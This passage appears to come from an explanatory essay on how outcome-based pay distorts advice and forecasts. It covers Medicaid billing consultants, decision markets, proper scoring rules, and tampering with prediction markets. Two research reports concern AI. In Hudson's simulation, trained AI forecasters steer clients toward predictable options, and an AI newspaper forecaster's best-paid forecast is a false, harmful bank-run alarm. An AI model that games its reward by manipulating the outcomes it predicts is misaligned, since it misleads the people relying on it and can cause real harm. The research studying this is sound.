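In Massachusetts the main consultant was the state university's medical school, which was also responsible for checking that school claims were correct. It earned 1% of the federal money from those claims, up to $950,000 a year. It had separate contingency-fee contracts with about 86 school districts to prepare their administrative cost claims. GAO thought this gave the appearance of a conflict of interest.

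### Who pays when the auditors object

Federal taxpayers pay for a doubtful claim at first. If auditors reject it, the federal government can recover the money from the state, as GAO recommended in Georgia and Massachusetts. States also generally have to pay the consultants' fees out of their own funds. New Jersey tried to pass part of these fees on to the federal government, and HHS, the federal health department, upheld a decision to refuse the state $7,978,278. Schools can lose money too. Georgia kept 16% of the federal money it claimed on behalf of school districts in 2003, and spent most of that on the consultant.

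Neither the state nor the consultant has much reason to avoid claims that auditors will probably reject. Suppose a consultant who takes 5% prepares a $1 million claim that auditors have a 90% chance of rejecting later. He earns $50,000 as soon as the federal government pays. If the state only has to return the money when auditors reject the claim, it will keep $100,000 on average, or $50,000 after the consultant's fee.

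Making the consultant refund his fee on rejected claims wouldn't solve this. He would still expect to earn $5,000, which is worth having if the claim takes him an afternoon. Penalizing the state would work better. If it had to pay about $56,000 extra for each rejected claim, it would no longer gain from this one and would have a reason to stop the consultant from filing it.

Later audits involved much larger sums. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026) lists federal findings against claims by three states that all used Public Consulting Group, a Boston firm whose fee depended on how much Medicaid money came in. Auditors questioned $606.7 million in New Jersey, $439 million in New York and $551 million in Pennsylvania.

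Much of this money depended on surveys that asked school staff how they spent their time. Earlier contractors in New Jersey had estimated that staff spent 16% of their time on work that Medicaid would cover. After Public Consulting Group took over, the figure was 62%. In the federal audit *New Jersey Claimed Hundreds of Millions in Unallowable or Unsupported Medicaid School-Based Reimbursement* (2017), the HHS Office of Inspector General said this was partly because the contractor had changed employees' answers so that their activities counted as Medicaid services. About half of New Jersey's total was for costs the rules didn't allow, and the rest for costs the state couldn't support with evidence.

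The contractor's fee depended on a number that the contractor had a hand in producing, much like the sales figures at Wells Fargo.

All three states disputed the findings. New York hired Public Consulting Group as an outside expert to show that its paperwork was in order, and the inspector general replied that the firm was reviewing its own work. By August 2026 none of the three had agreed to repay the money. Michigan had agreed to return $954,408 over an earlier audit.

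These audits can't show how often contingency-fee consultants make improper claims, because the inspector general set out to find such claims. The audit series began after a review found unsupported time surveys by one consultant, according to its announcement, *Medicaid School-Based Costs Claimed Based on Contingency Fee Contractor Coding*. Federal officials also lack a full list of who uses such consultants. GAO had urged them to ask states routinely, and to seek new powers if states refused. According to GAO's follow-up, *Enhancing Medicaid Payment Oversight*, the agency that runs Medicaid said it had no authority to make states disclose their use of these consultants, and a proposal to change the law failed.

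### Consulting fees in 2025 and 2026

Pay for results is now spreading in business consulting, where firms have traditionally charged for their time. In November 2025 Michael Birshan, who runs McKinsey in the UK, Ireland and Israel, told reporters that the firm was making more performance-based arrangements with clients. *AI is reshaping how McKinsey makes money*, in Business Insider, reported that about a quarter of the firm's global fees now depended on outcomes.

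Clients are asking to pay for results partly because consultants now use AI, which makes hours a poor guide to what the work is worth. Hobson's *When McKinsey can't justify the hours, what does that mean for the rest of us?* (2026) describes a *Financial Times* column on the pressure McKinsey faces to link its fees to cuts in clients' costs or increases in their profits or market share.

McKinsey is one firm, and its figure comes from an executive with a service to sell, so it is a weak guide to the industry. According to the Miami Herald, the client usually still pays a fixed minimum, and the rest of the fee depends on whether the project meets an agreed target. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the firm's income is at risk in the way a merger bank's is.

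These targets are closer to what clients want than closing a deal, but a consultant can still meet them in ways that hurt the client. He can cut this year's costs by recommending that a factory put off maintenance, or raise market share by recommending prices that lose money. A client who agrees to pay for lower costs should therefore decide in advance how long costs must stay low and what the consultant may not cut.

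## Advisers whose recommendation decides which outcome is seen

A company that follows a consultant's advice learns how the recommended plan turned out, but not how the rejected plans would have done. If it closes its older factory on his advice and profits fall, the consultant can say that closing the newer one would have been worse, and nobody can check. A weather forecaster can't make this excuse, because everyone sees whether it rained, whatever he predicted.

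Some recommendations can easily be checked even if the client ignores them. An investor, for example, can look up the later price of shares that her adviser told her not to buy. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) shows that in such cases the client can base the adviser's pay on what the recommended choice would have earned her, whether or not she made it. This becomes difficult when her choice determines which results she sees.

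### Making a rival look incompetent

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed "decision markets" as a way to get advice from many people. The client opens a separate betting market for each option, where traders bet on how it will turn out if she chooses it. She picks the option with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others. In the version theorists usually study, each trader can change a market's forecast and is paid according to how much the change improves the forecast's score.

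In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a project manager choosing between two developers, A and B. The markets give A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. A trader believes A's chance is 70% and agrees with the market about B. If he only corrects the forecast for A, the manager still hires B and cancels the bets on A, so the trader earns nothing. But if he also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, and the trader is paid for improving the forecast for A.

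Suppose the market pays $100 times the reduction in the Brier loss, the squared error of the forecast, and nobody trades after him. He then expects to earn $100 × (0.7 − 0.6)² = $1 by lying and nothing by being honest. The lie about B costs him nothing because B isn't hired, so it is never tested. The manager hires a developer who is ten percentage points less likely than B to finish on time.

A trader can even profit by getting the client to choose an option he believes is overrated. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit, but one trader believes the chance is only one-third. He agrees with the market that wind has a 40% chance. If he reports both beliefs honestly, the company picks wind and he earns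 nothing. If he reports one-third for solar but falsely says that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and he is paid for correcting the market's forecast for solar.

These traders care which option the client picks only because it affects their own scores, so their conflict of interest comes entirely from the contract.

### Predictable options score better

The same problem arises with a single forecaster. Othman and Sandholm (2010) imagined a client who always picks the option with the higher forecast. She has two options, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance. Suppose she pays the forecaster $100 minus $100 times the Brier loss. If he reports honestly, he expects $75. If he says the better option has only a 20% chance, she picks the other one, and he expects $81.25 because its result is easier to predict.

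*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) compares this to a traffic forecaster who finds jams on Route A hard to predict. He can announce a terrible jam there so that every driver takes Route B, where his forecasts are reliable, and nobody discovers that Route A would have been clear.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can solve this problem for a client who always picks the option with the highest forecast. A rule is symmetric if swapping "success" and "failure" leaves the score unchanged, as with the Brier and logarithmic scores. Under such a rule, an honest forecaster expects the same score from an option with an 80% chance of success as from one with a 20% chance, so he has no reason to steer the client towards the 80% option. Under the Brier score, he would prefer her to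 choose an option with a 10% chance, because its result is more predictable than either.

An asymmetric scoring rule solves the problem for a single forecaster, but not for a decision market. Othman and Sandholm showed that if the client always picks the option with the highest forecast, no scoring rule can give every trader in the market a reason to be honest.

### Paying the adviser in shares

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, worked out every contract that solves the problem for a single adviser. In their model, the adviser recommends a plan and forecasts its result. The client carries out the plan, sees the result and pays him by a decision scoring rule, a formula that depends on his forecast and the result. The rule is proper if he can do no better than to recommend the plan that is best for her and forecast its result honestly.

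The Brier score fails this test badly. The table compares it with a contract that pays the adviser in shares of the client's success:

| Chance that the recommended plan succeeds | Adviser's average pay under the Brier contract | Adviser's average profit from shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $0 |
| 25% | $81.25 | $6.25 |
| 50% | $75 | $25 |
| 80% | $84 | $64 |

Under the Brier contract, the adviser earns more by recommending a plan that is certain to fail than by recommending one with an even chance of success. Few clients would carry out a plan that their adviser predicts will fail. But when he chooses between plausible plans, the same incentive favours one with a predictable result over a better one with an uncertain result.

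Under the share contract, each share pays $1 if the plan succeeds. The client offers the adviser up to 200 shares, at a price that rises evenly from nothing for the first to $1 for the last. The adviser keeps buying until the price reaches what he thinks a share is worth. If he recommends a plan with an 80% chance of success, he buys 160 shares for $64 and expects them to pay $128. With a 50% plan, he buys 100 shares for $25 and expects $50. The better the plan, the more he expects to earn, and the client can work out his forecast from the number of shares he buys.

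This contract pays the same as the Brier contract plus a $100 bonus for success, minus a fixed $100. A client can therefore fix the Brier contract by adding a success bonus as large as the maximum fee. With a smaller bonus, there would still be some pairs of plans for which the adviser earns more by recommending the worse one. Othman and Sandholm found this formula for plans that either succeed or fail, and *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extended it to plans with more than two possible results.

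Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, apart from some borderline cases, every proper decision scoring rule gives or sells the adviser shares in the client's result. If y is her result and m is his forecast of its average value, the rule must have the form

pay = n(m) × y − (price of n(m) shares) + a constant.

Here n(m) is the number of shares he gets, which can't be negative and can't fall as his forecast rises. The price of each extra share must equal the lowest forecast at which he would buy it. In the simplest case, he gets a fixed number of shares for free. He then has a reason to recommend the best plan, but the client can no longer infer from the number of shares how good he thinks it is.

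The adviser's pay must also rise with the client's gains and fall with the client's losses at the same constant rate, unlike a fund manager's performance fee, which rises with gains but doesn't fall with losses. If the adviser can't afford to lose money, the client can add a fixed fee large enough to cover the adviser's largest possible loss.

### Why shares don't reveal risk

Suppose one plan will earn $1 million for certain and another has equal chances of earning nothing or $2 million. A share that pays $1 for each million earned is worth $1 on average under both plans, so the adviser would buy the same number of shares in either case. The client learns what his plan is worth on average, but not that it might earn nothing.

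Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that no proper rule can give the adviser a positive reason to reveal more than this average. If the client paid him a little extra for recommending the predictable plan, he would recommend it even when the risky one was slightly better. A client who dislikes risk can define her result accordingly, for example by counting the second million as worth less than the first. His recommendation will then reflect her dislike of risk, but she will still learn only the average of the result she defined.

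She can ask for a full forecast of anything his recommendation doesn't influence. If she already holds a confidential sales report, for example, she can ask him to predict what is in it and pay him by the Brier score.

Boeken and colleagues found that a client can also get an honest forecast of risk if she knows the minimum gap in average value between her options. Suppose the best plan's average value always exceeds the next best's by more than $50,000, and the adviser holds a 1% share. Recommending the wrong plan then costs him more than $500 on average, so she can safely add an accuracy bonus of up to $500 for a full forecast of the recommended plan. They suggest that a client might know the gap when deciding on something like a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign, but most clients who need advice probably don't.

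Boeken and colleagues also offer a method for clients who make the same choice many times. The client compares the forecast with how often the option actually succeeded, and subtracts an estimate of the error caused by chance. She needs at least two results from each option she uses. An honest forecaster then expects the same score whether the option is easy or hard to predict, so he gains nothing by steering her towards an easy one. But unlike a share, this score gives him no reason to care whether she chooses well.

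To pay in shares, the client must express everything she wants as a single number and measure it. The hotel owner, for example, would have to put a price on damp walls and lost guests and subtract it from the savings on her heating bill. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that paying this way can fail if the plan changes what the client wants or her ability to report it honestly.

### Several advisers

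Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that when several advisers know different things, the client must not let any of them profit from the project's failure. This rules out short-selling shares in the project, which means selling shares one doesn't own in order to gain if the price falls. Traders in ordinary markets do this when they think a price is too high, but here a trader who had bet against the project finishing on time would gain by talking the manager into hiring the slower developer.

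The client also can't pay an adviser according to how much his information changes her mind. He must expect the same pay for evidence that overturns her plan as for evidence that confirms it, if either would lead him to expect the same average result and the same reports from the other advisers. Even an adviser whose information turns out to be useless may earn something. The only remedy Oesterheld and Conitzer could see was to set each adviser's reward in advance, according to how useful the client expects his kind of information to be.

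These limits apply when an adviser's report could still change the decision. If the client will follow one adviser's recommendation whatever anyone else says, she can pay him in shares and pay a second adviser by the Brier score to forecast the result. The second adviser can tell her honestly about the risk, but only after she has committed to the plan.

Hudson showed that a client with at least two forecasters who know the same things can get honest forecasts before she makes her decision. Each forecaster earns his own score minus the average score of the others. In one version of the contract, the client believes the most favourable forecast she receives for each option and picks the option that looks best.

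In the earlier example, the options have a 50% and a 25% chance of success. Suppose each of two forecasters receives $100 times the difference between his score and his rival's, paying his rival if the difference is negative. If both are honest, they break even. If one says that the better option has only a 20% chance, the client still picks it because she believes his rival, and the liar expects to lose $100 × (0.5 − 0.2)² = $9 to the rival. If both tell this lie and she picks the worse option, they forecast it equally well and break even, but either could have expected to gain $9 by telling the truth about the better one.

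The client only has to see what happened and know which forecast she prefers. She doesn't have to put a value on her result, as she would with shares. The main weakness of Hudson's proof is that it assumes the forecasters know the same things. That assumption is also why the proof doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer, whose limits apply to advisers with different information.

Hudson also tried training AI models through competition, in a small simulation with eight options and eight possible outcomes. When Hudson trained models to make accurate forecasts and let them learn from their effect on the client's choice, they learned to steer the client towards predictable options. Their forecasts became more accurate for the options the client chose but less accurate for the options overall, and the client's results stopped improving early. When models competed against copies of themselves,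 their forecasts of all the options became more accurate and the client's results kept improving. Competition also removed steering that a model had already learned. But Hudson deliberately built the incentive to steer into the training, so the experiment doesn't show how often other training methods would create that incentive.

### Choosing at random

The other main repair gives every option some chance of being the one the client tries. She then divides each forecaster's score by the probability of the option she chose. Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. When she hires the less favoured developer, she multiplies the payments by 20. If d is the probability of choosing an option and S is the ordinary score for its forecast, that option adds

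d × (S ÷ d) = S

to a forecaster's expected pay. On average he earns as much as if she had tried every option and scored all his forecasts, so he gains nothing by influencing her choice.

In the two-developer example, the trader now expects to earn $1 for correcting the forecast for A, whichever developer the manager is more likely to hire. Lowering the forecast for B from 80% to 69% would cost him $1.21 on average, so he leaves it alone.

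The client gets an honest forecast for every option, including its risks, and doesn't have to put a value on the results. But she does have to know the exact probability with which she chose each option. Chen and colleagues proved that every option must have some chance of being chosen, because otherwise no contract can give traders a positive reason to be honest about all of them. In their 2014 paper, they showed that a client who only wants one adviser's recommendation doesn't need to choose at random.

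Because of the random choice, the manager will hire the worse developer 5% of the time, which lowers her average chance of an on-time finish by only half a percentage point. But a hospital choosing between treatments may have some that it should never try.

The client can make bad choices less often, but the payments then get larger. If she gives A a 5% chance and hires A, the trader who raised A's forecast from 60% to 70% earns $140 if A finishes on time and owes $260 if A is late. If A has a 0.1% chance, those sums become $7,000 and $13,000. An adviser with limited liability couldn't accept such a contract, and the client's worst possible loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

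Chen and colleagues calculate the smallest chance she can afford to give any option by dividing the largest possible payment, before scaling, by her budget. If that payment is $100 and her budget is $2,000, each option needs at least a 5% chance. With 20 options, each would get exactly 5%, so she would have to choose at random and the forecasts would be no use to her. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that would pass the risk of large payments to a third party.

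The manager would also find it hard to keep her promise. Once she has read the forecasts, she would do better to hire the faster developer than to risk hiring the slower one. Chen and colleagues admitted that expecting her to take that risk was "simply not credible". If traders expect her to break the promise, they have the same reason to lie as before.

Random choice is easier to accept when a bad choice does little harm. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) chose partly at random which of 41 published social science experiments to repeat. They gave 162 researchers $50 each to bet on which results would hold up. They promised to repeat the 12 experiments with the highest market prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17. Each of those 17 had a 2 in 17 chance of being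 repeated, so bets on the two drawn paid 8.5 times the usual amount.

The results held up in ten of the 12 experiments with the highest prices and four of the 12 with the lowest. This shows that a decision market with random choice can produce useful forecasts in practice. It doesn't show that random choice made traders more honest, because Holzmeister and colleagues didn't run a second market without it.

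### When the adviser has a stake in the decision

Shares and random choice both assume that the adviser cares only about what the contract pays him. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) studies advisers who also care about the decision. In its main example, a company's strategy chief asks the head of a division how likely high demand for a new product is. The chief will develop the product if the division head reports a high enough probability. He gains influence in the company if she develops it, so he has a reason to exaggerate.

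Suppose she develops the product if he says the chance is at least 50%, and pays him $10,000 minus $10,000 times the Brier loss. Development is worth $500 to him. If he believes the chance is 40% but says 50%, he loses $100 in expected pay and gains $500 from development. He will exaggerate whenever he believes the chance is between about 28% and 50%.

Boutilier proposes paying the adviser a proper score minus his private gain from whatever the client decides. If the client deducts $500 whenever she develops the product, the division head no longer gains by influencing her. Paying him an extra $500 whenever she doesn't develop it would remove the same incentive but cost her more. However, he might refuse to take part if she only makes deductions. Boutilier proved that every proper contract in his model must subtract the adviser's private gain in this way.

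The client therefore has to know what each decision is worth to the adviser. A company that hires a bank to advise on an acquisition knows the success fee it agreed to pay, but it may not know that the bank also hopes to win business from the target company.

An approximate figure is still useful. If the strategy chief's estimate is within $100 of the true value, the division head will mislead her only when he believes the chance is within ten percentage points of her threshold. Mistakes in that range tend to do less harm, because the decision was close. Boutilier proved general limits of this kind on how far an adviser will exaggerate and how much the client can lose as a result. The client can tighten these limits by choosing a score that punishes errors most heavily near her threshold.

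Boutilier's model leaves out the problem of unseen results by assuming that demand for the product doesn't depend on the decision and can be observed whatever the client decides. A client who pays for forecasts of what each option would achieve has to deal with both problems.

Two papers from 2026 consider clients who face more of this conflict. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies a client who chooses both how to score an adviser and when to approve what he proposes. It finds that her best approval rule destroys his incentive to report honestly. In *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026), the client doesn't know the adviser's stake, so the contract has to get him to reveal both his stake and his forecast. She can get him to report both honestly, but she has to pay him extra, and this cost also affects which decision is best for her.

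## Forecasters who can change the event they are paid to predict

A forecaster who can influence an event may find it easier to change the event than to predict it. There have been several recent examples in prediction markets. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents is a forecast of a 30% chance. Traders earn money only from results, and each market needs a rule for deciding what the result was.

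The temperature reading at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris suddenly rose by 5°C on the evening of 15 April 2026. It had jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April, and each spike set that day's highest reading, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Polymarket used these readings to settle bets on the daily high. One trader bet $119 that Paris would pass the equivalent of 64°F on 15 April and made a $21,398 profit, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

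No other weather station in the area recorded the spike, and the bet was 20 times larger than the trader's usual ones. The trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. People online suspected that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but when NPR reported the case, the police had not established what happened. Polymarket has since switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, but somebody could heat that one too. If Polymarket used the median of three nearby stations, a cheat would have to tamper with two of them.

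A month earlier, bettors had tried to change a news report. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the market's rules a missile that Israel intercepted didn't count as a strike. Those who had bet "no" therefore wanted Fabian to write that only debris from an intercepted missile had fallen.

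Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, describes how polite emails turned into threats. Someone circulated a forged message in which he seemed to agree to a correction. A bettor offered another journalist a share of his winnings to persuade Fabian to make one. A man who said he and others stood to lose $900,000 then threatened Fabian's life and mentioned his parents and siblings. Fabian left the report as it was and went to the police. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved. Fabian worried that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings.

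Some events are easy to change without tampering or threats. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Those words were part of an $84,000 market on what people would say during the call, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Whether or not Armstrong had anything at stake, he showed that one person could settle such a market in a few seconds.

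### Knowing about an event and influencing it

News reports often discuss these incidents together with insider trading, which is a different problem. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes two criminal cases. US prosecutors accused a special forces soldier of betting on the American raid against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and he pleaded not guilty. They also charged a Google employee with using inside information to make more than $1 million betting on what people were searching for.

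An insider bets on what he knows without changing the event. His bets cost other traders money and may give away secrets, but they move the price towards the truth, which helps anyone who wants a good forecast. Tampering moves the price away from the truth. Traders who had forecast the Paris weather correctly lost money because the thermometer was wrong.

Some people can both predict an event and change it. Kalshi, a prediction market, suspended three candidates for Congress for betting on their own races. A candidate knows more about his campaign than the public does and can also lose on purpose.

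*Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the American rules as of September 2026. It calls the use of confidential knowledge "informational risk" and the power to influence the event "structural risk". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees the American markets, has a rule against fraud and deception. In general, trading on private information breaks that rule only if the trader obtained or used the information deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. Trying to influence the event can also lead to penalties or a criminal conviction.

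Some sites ban conduct that the government may be unable to prosecute, so they are left to do much of the policing. Kalshi told ABC News that it opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first quarter of 2026. Among other checks, it compares traders' names with lists of campaign staff. Such checks can find people with a known connection to an event, but not a stranger who walks up to a weather station. The Paris bet was also outside the CFTC's rules because the trader placed it on Polymarket's unregulated overseas exchange.

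The rules are still changing. A CFTC advisory committee discussed manipulation of these markets at its first meeting, in August 2026, and dozens of states have sued to have the sites regulated as gambling businesses.

### Why a score for accuracy rewards tampering

Proper scoring rules are designed for forecasters who can't affect the event, so a client who pays with one may not avoid these problems.

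Suppose a company asks its sales director how likely it is to meet its annual target, and pays him $100 minus $100 times the Brier loss. If he reports the true chance, p, his expected loss is p(1 − p). At 50% that is 0.25, so he expects $75. If he can move the chance to 90%, his expected loss falls to 0.09 and his expected pay rises to $91.

He might do this by working harder, which is what the company wants. But he would also earn $91 on average by moving the chance to 10%, and that may only require leaving some orders until January. The Brier score rewards him for making the result predictable, whichever result it is.

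The reward for each extra point of predictability also grows as the event becomes more predictable. Moving the chance from 50% to 60% raises his expected pay by $1, while moving it from 80% to 90% raises it by $7. A forecaster therefore gains almost nothing from a little influence over a very uncertain event, but he has a real incentive to settle the event if he can. Every strictly proper scoring rule creates some incentive of this kind, because the curve of an honest forecaster's expected pay against the chance of the event always bends upwards, so its highest point is at 0% or 100%.

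The director can also forecast first and act afterwards. Once he has said 90%, each percentage point he adds to the true chance is worth 80 cents to him. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) studies people who forecast their own behaviour, such as workers who collect local information for a client. A worker paid by the Brier score can get a perfect score by saying he will certainly go somewhere and then going, or by saying he certainly won't and staying at home.

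The fee in this contract limits an honest forecaster's gain from making the event certain to at most $25 on average, so he has no financial reason to do anything that costs him more than that. Betting markets can offer far more for a small stake, because the less likely an event seemed, the more a bettor earns per dollar by making it happen. The Paris trader made about 180 times the original bet because other traders had thought such a warm day very unlikely.

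*Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who work on a project and bet on whether it will succeed. If they gain or lose from hard work itself, by an amount within a certain range, they work exactly as hard as they would without the market and forecast honestly. If hard work affects them only through their bets, they may slack off and mislead the market. This suggests that companies should keep the bets small compared with what employees gain or lose from the work itself. But in the model, an employee who loses out by working hard slacks off with or without the market, so the result means only that betting doesn't make things worse.

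### Rules that never reward harm

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) worked out which proper scoring rules never give a forecaster a reason to harm the client. Such a rule must pay the sales director at least as much when the company meets its target as when it misses, whatever he has forecast.

The Brier contract fails this test for any forecast below 50%. If he says 10%, he gets $99 if the company misses its target and $19 if it succeeds. The company can correct this by adding the $100 success bonus from the previous section, so that he gets $99 for a miss and $119 for a success. With the bonus, the Brier contract pays the same as the share contract plus a fixed $100.

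| True chance of meeting the target | Average pay under the Brier contract | Average pay with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $91 | $101 |
| 50% | $75 | $125 |
| 90% | $91 | $181 |

The company can use the bonus only if it knows which result it prefers, and the bonus raises the most it might have to pay from $100 to $200.

Shi and colleagues proved that a client with n forecasters who wants this protection may have to pay on the order of n times as much as one who goes without it.

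A client who doesn't need the protection can save money by running a market that pays only for improvements to the forecast. Suppose the market's forecast is 50% and ten employees know the true chance is 80%. The first to trade corrects the forecast and expects to earn $9. The other nine earn nothing because they have nothing to add. However many people trade, the client pays only for the difference between the first forecast and the last.

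But such a market also has to pay people who lower the forecast. Someone who moves it from 80% to 50% gains $39 if the company misses its target and loses $21 if the company meets it, so he has a reason to sabotage sales. Oesterheld and Conitzer ruled out short-selling in decision markets for the same reason.

To prevent this, the client has to give every forecaster a separate contract under which he never gains from failure. If she gives all ten employees the share contract, each expects a profit of $64, and she pays $640 for information she could have got from the market for $9. She could make each contract smaller, but then nobody would have much reason to study the question. In an erratum, Shi and colleagues defined the minimum incentive that she must preserve, and pay for, in each forecaster's contract. He must not be able to earn nearly the best possible pay by giving the same forecast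 whatever he knows.

Di and colleagues recall that the US Congress shut down plans for markets on terrorism because it feared that terrorists would bet on an attack and then carry it out. A rule that never rewards harm would remove this incentive, because traders could earn more only when no attack happened. But most days pass without an attack, so the government would be paying nearly all traders nearly all the time.

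### Audits and penalties

A client can also try to catch people who tamper. Suppose the police catch one tamperer in ten, take back his winnings and fine him. To make tampering unprofitable on average, the fine must be more than nine times the winnings, or about $193,000 for a profit like the one in Paris. Many people who bet $119 couldn't pay that. This problem, limited liability again, is one reason to have criminal penalties as well as fines.

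Audits are harder when a forecaster influences an event only by publishing his forecast. If a trusted economist predicts high inflation, people may rush to buy things before prices rise, and so cause the inflation. The economist has done nothing except publish his forecast, so an investigator would have to find out what he really believed.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, modelled this kind of influence. In one version, publishing a forecast moves the event's chance part of the way towards it:

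new chance = α × forecast + (1 − α) × original chance.

Here α measures how much influence the forecast has. Suppose α is 0.25, the original chance is 70%, and the forecaster again receives $100 minus $100 times the Brier loss. If he says 70%, he expects $79. If he says 80%, the chance rises to 72.5% and he expects $79.50. The higher forecast makes the event slightly more predictable but also overstates its chance.

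Chan then added audits that are more likely to expose larger lies. In the example, suppose the expected penalty is $2 for a ten-point exaggeration and grows with the square of the exaggeration. The forecaster now does best by exaggerating by two points instead of ten. If the penalty is ten times larger, he exaggerates by about a quarter of a point.

No penalty of this kind eliminates the exaggeration. Chan proved that under any strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecast is the most profitable one only if the original chance is 0%, 50% or 100%. The expected penalty for a very small lie is tiny compared with the gain, just as the loss from a slightly inaccurate forecast is tiny compared with the profit from an outside interest.

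Chan's solution is for the client to pay a flat fee instead of paying for accuracy, and to keep the audits. The forecaster's report can then affect only his expected penalty, so he does best by telling the truth. This is a form of process-based pay, because the auditor checks whether the forecast was honest and ignores what happened afterwards.

But a flat fee gives the forecaster no reason to find out the truth. Chan acknowledged that the model assumes the forecaster already knows it. The model also assumes that the auditor can tell a large lie from a small one, although a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. A company can demand an economist's private emails and fine him if they contradict his forecast. Chan thought it unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

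Chan's definition of honesty can also count an accurate forecast as dishonest. In a second version of the model, confident forecasts make an event less certain, as when voters stay at home because they have read that their candidate is sure to win. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 80% would lower the chance to about 69%, so a forecaster who wants to be accurate should publish 73%, which would lower the chance to exactly that figure. Chan's audit would penalize him for saying 73%, because it treats only the original 80% as honest.

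### Forecasts that remain true after publication

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, instead call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after accounting for the forecast's influence. The 73% forecast passes this test. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point, because a forecaster who accounts for the effect of publishing it arrives at the same number.

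An event can have several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. If the published chance is p, the true chance becomes

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so a forecast of any of these is accurate. The $100 Brier contract pays very different amounts for them:

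| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Forecaster's average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | $91.00 |
| 60% | 60% | $76.00 |
| 90% | 90% | $91.00 |
| 100% | 94.6% | $94.60 |

If his forecast is accurate, the forecaster earns as much when it makes a bank run probable as when it prevents one. He earns the most by announcing that a run is certain, which is false and would harm the bank more than any other forecast.

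Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only accurate forecast isn't the best-paid one. They also proved that, under fairly broad assumptions about how forecasts influence events, accurate forecasts between 0% and 100% are almost never the best-paid ones. They then simulated 948 simple, randomly generated cases under the Brier score, each with five possible outcomes. The best-paid forecasts were typically off by the equivalent of moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Real forecasts may have much less influence than the simulated ones did.

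A special scoring rule can make the error as small as the client likes if there are only two possible outcomes and she knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But the rule must then reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a human expert who might have millions of dollars at stake near 67% and only a few cents near 50%. They also proved that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

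They prefer to change how the forecaster learns. After each forecast, he looks at how often the event happened and moves his next forecast towards that figure. He treats the result as given and doesn't consider which forecast would have made it easier to predict. For an AI forecaster, this means choosing a training method that corrects its errors but does not reward it for influencing events.

In the bank example, a forecaster who starts at 50% finds that the true chance is 47.6%, so he lowers his forecast and gradually approaches 10%. One who starts at 70% finds that the true chance is 71.8%, so he raises his forecast and approaches 90%. Both end up accurate, but the second has made a bank run likely. This method removes the incentive to choose a harmful fixed point, but the forecaster can still reach one by accident. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a client could use such forecasts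 only when there is a single fixed point and she would be happy with it.

Earlier work on AI forecasters tried to remove the forecast's influence altogether by asking what would happen in a world the forecast couldn't affect. For example, the newspaper could ask for the chance of a run if it published nothing. That avoids self-fulfilling forecasts, but readers would want to know what will happen now that the newspaper has published a forecast.

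### Competing forecasters

Competition can also reduce the incentive to steer events. Under Hudson's contract, described in the previous section, each forecaster earns his own score minus his rivals' average. Making an event more predictable doesn't help him if his rivals know he has done it, because their scores improve as much as his.

This payment rule discourages the false alarm about the bank, which was the best-paid forecast for a single forecaster on the ordinary Brier contract. Suppose the newspaper has two forecasters, publishes the average of their forecasts and pays each $100 times the difference between his score and the other's. If both say that a run is certain, they break even, but either could expect to gain about 37 cents by saying 95% instead, which is closer to the true probability.

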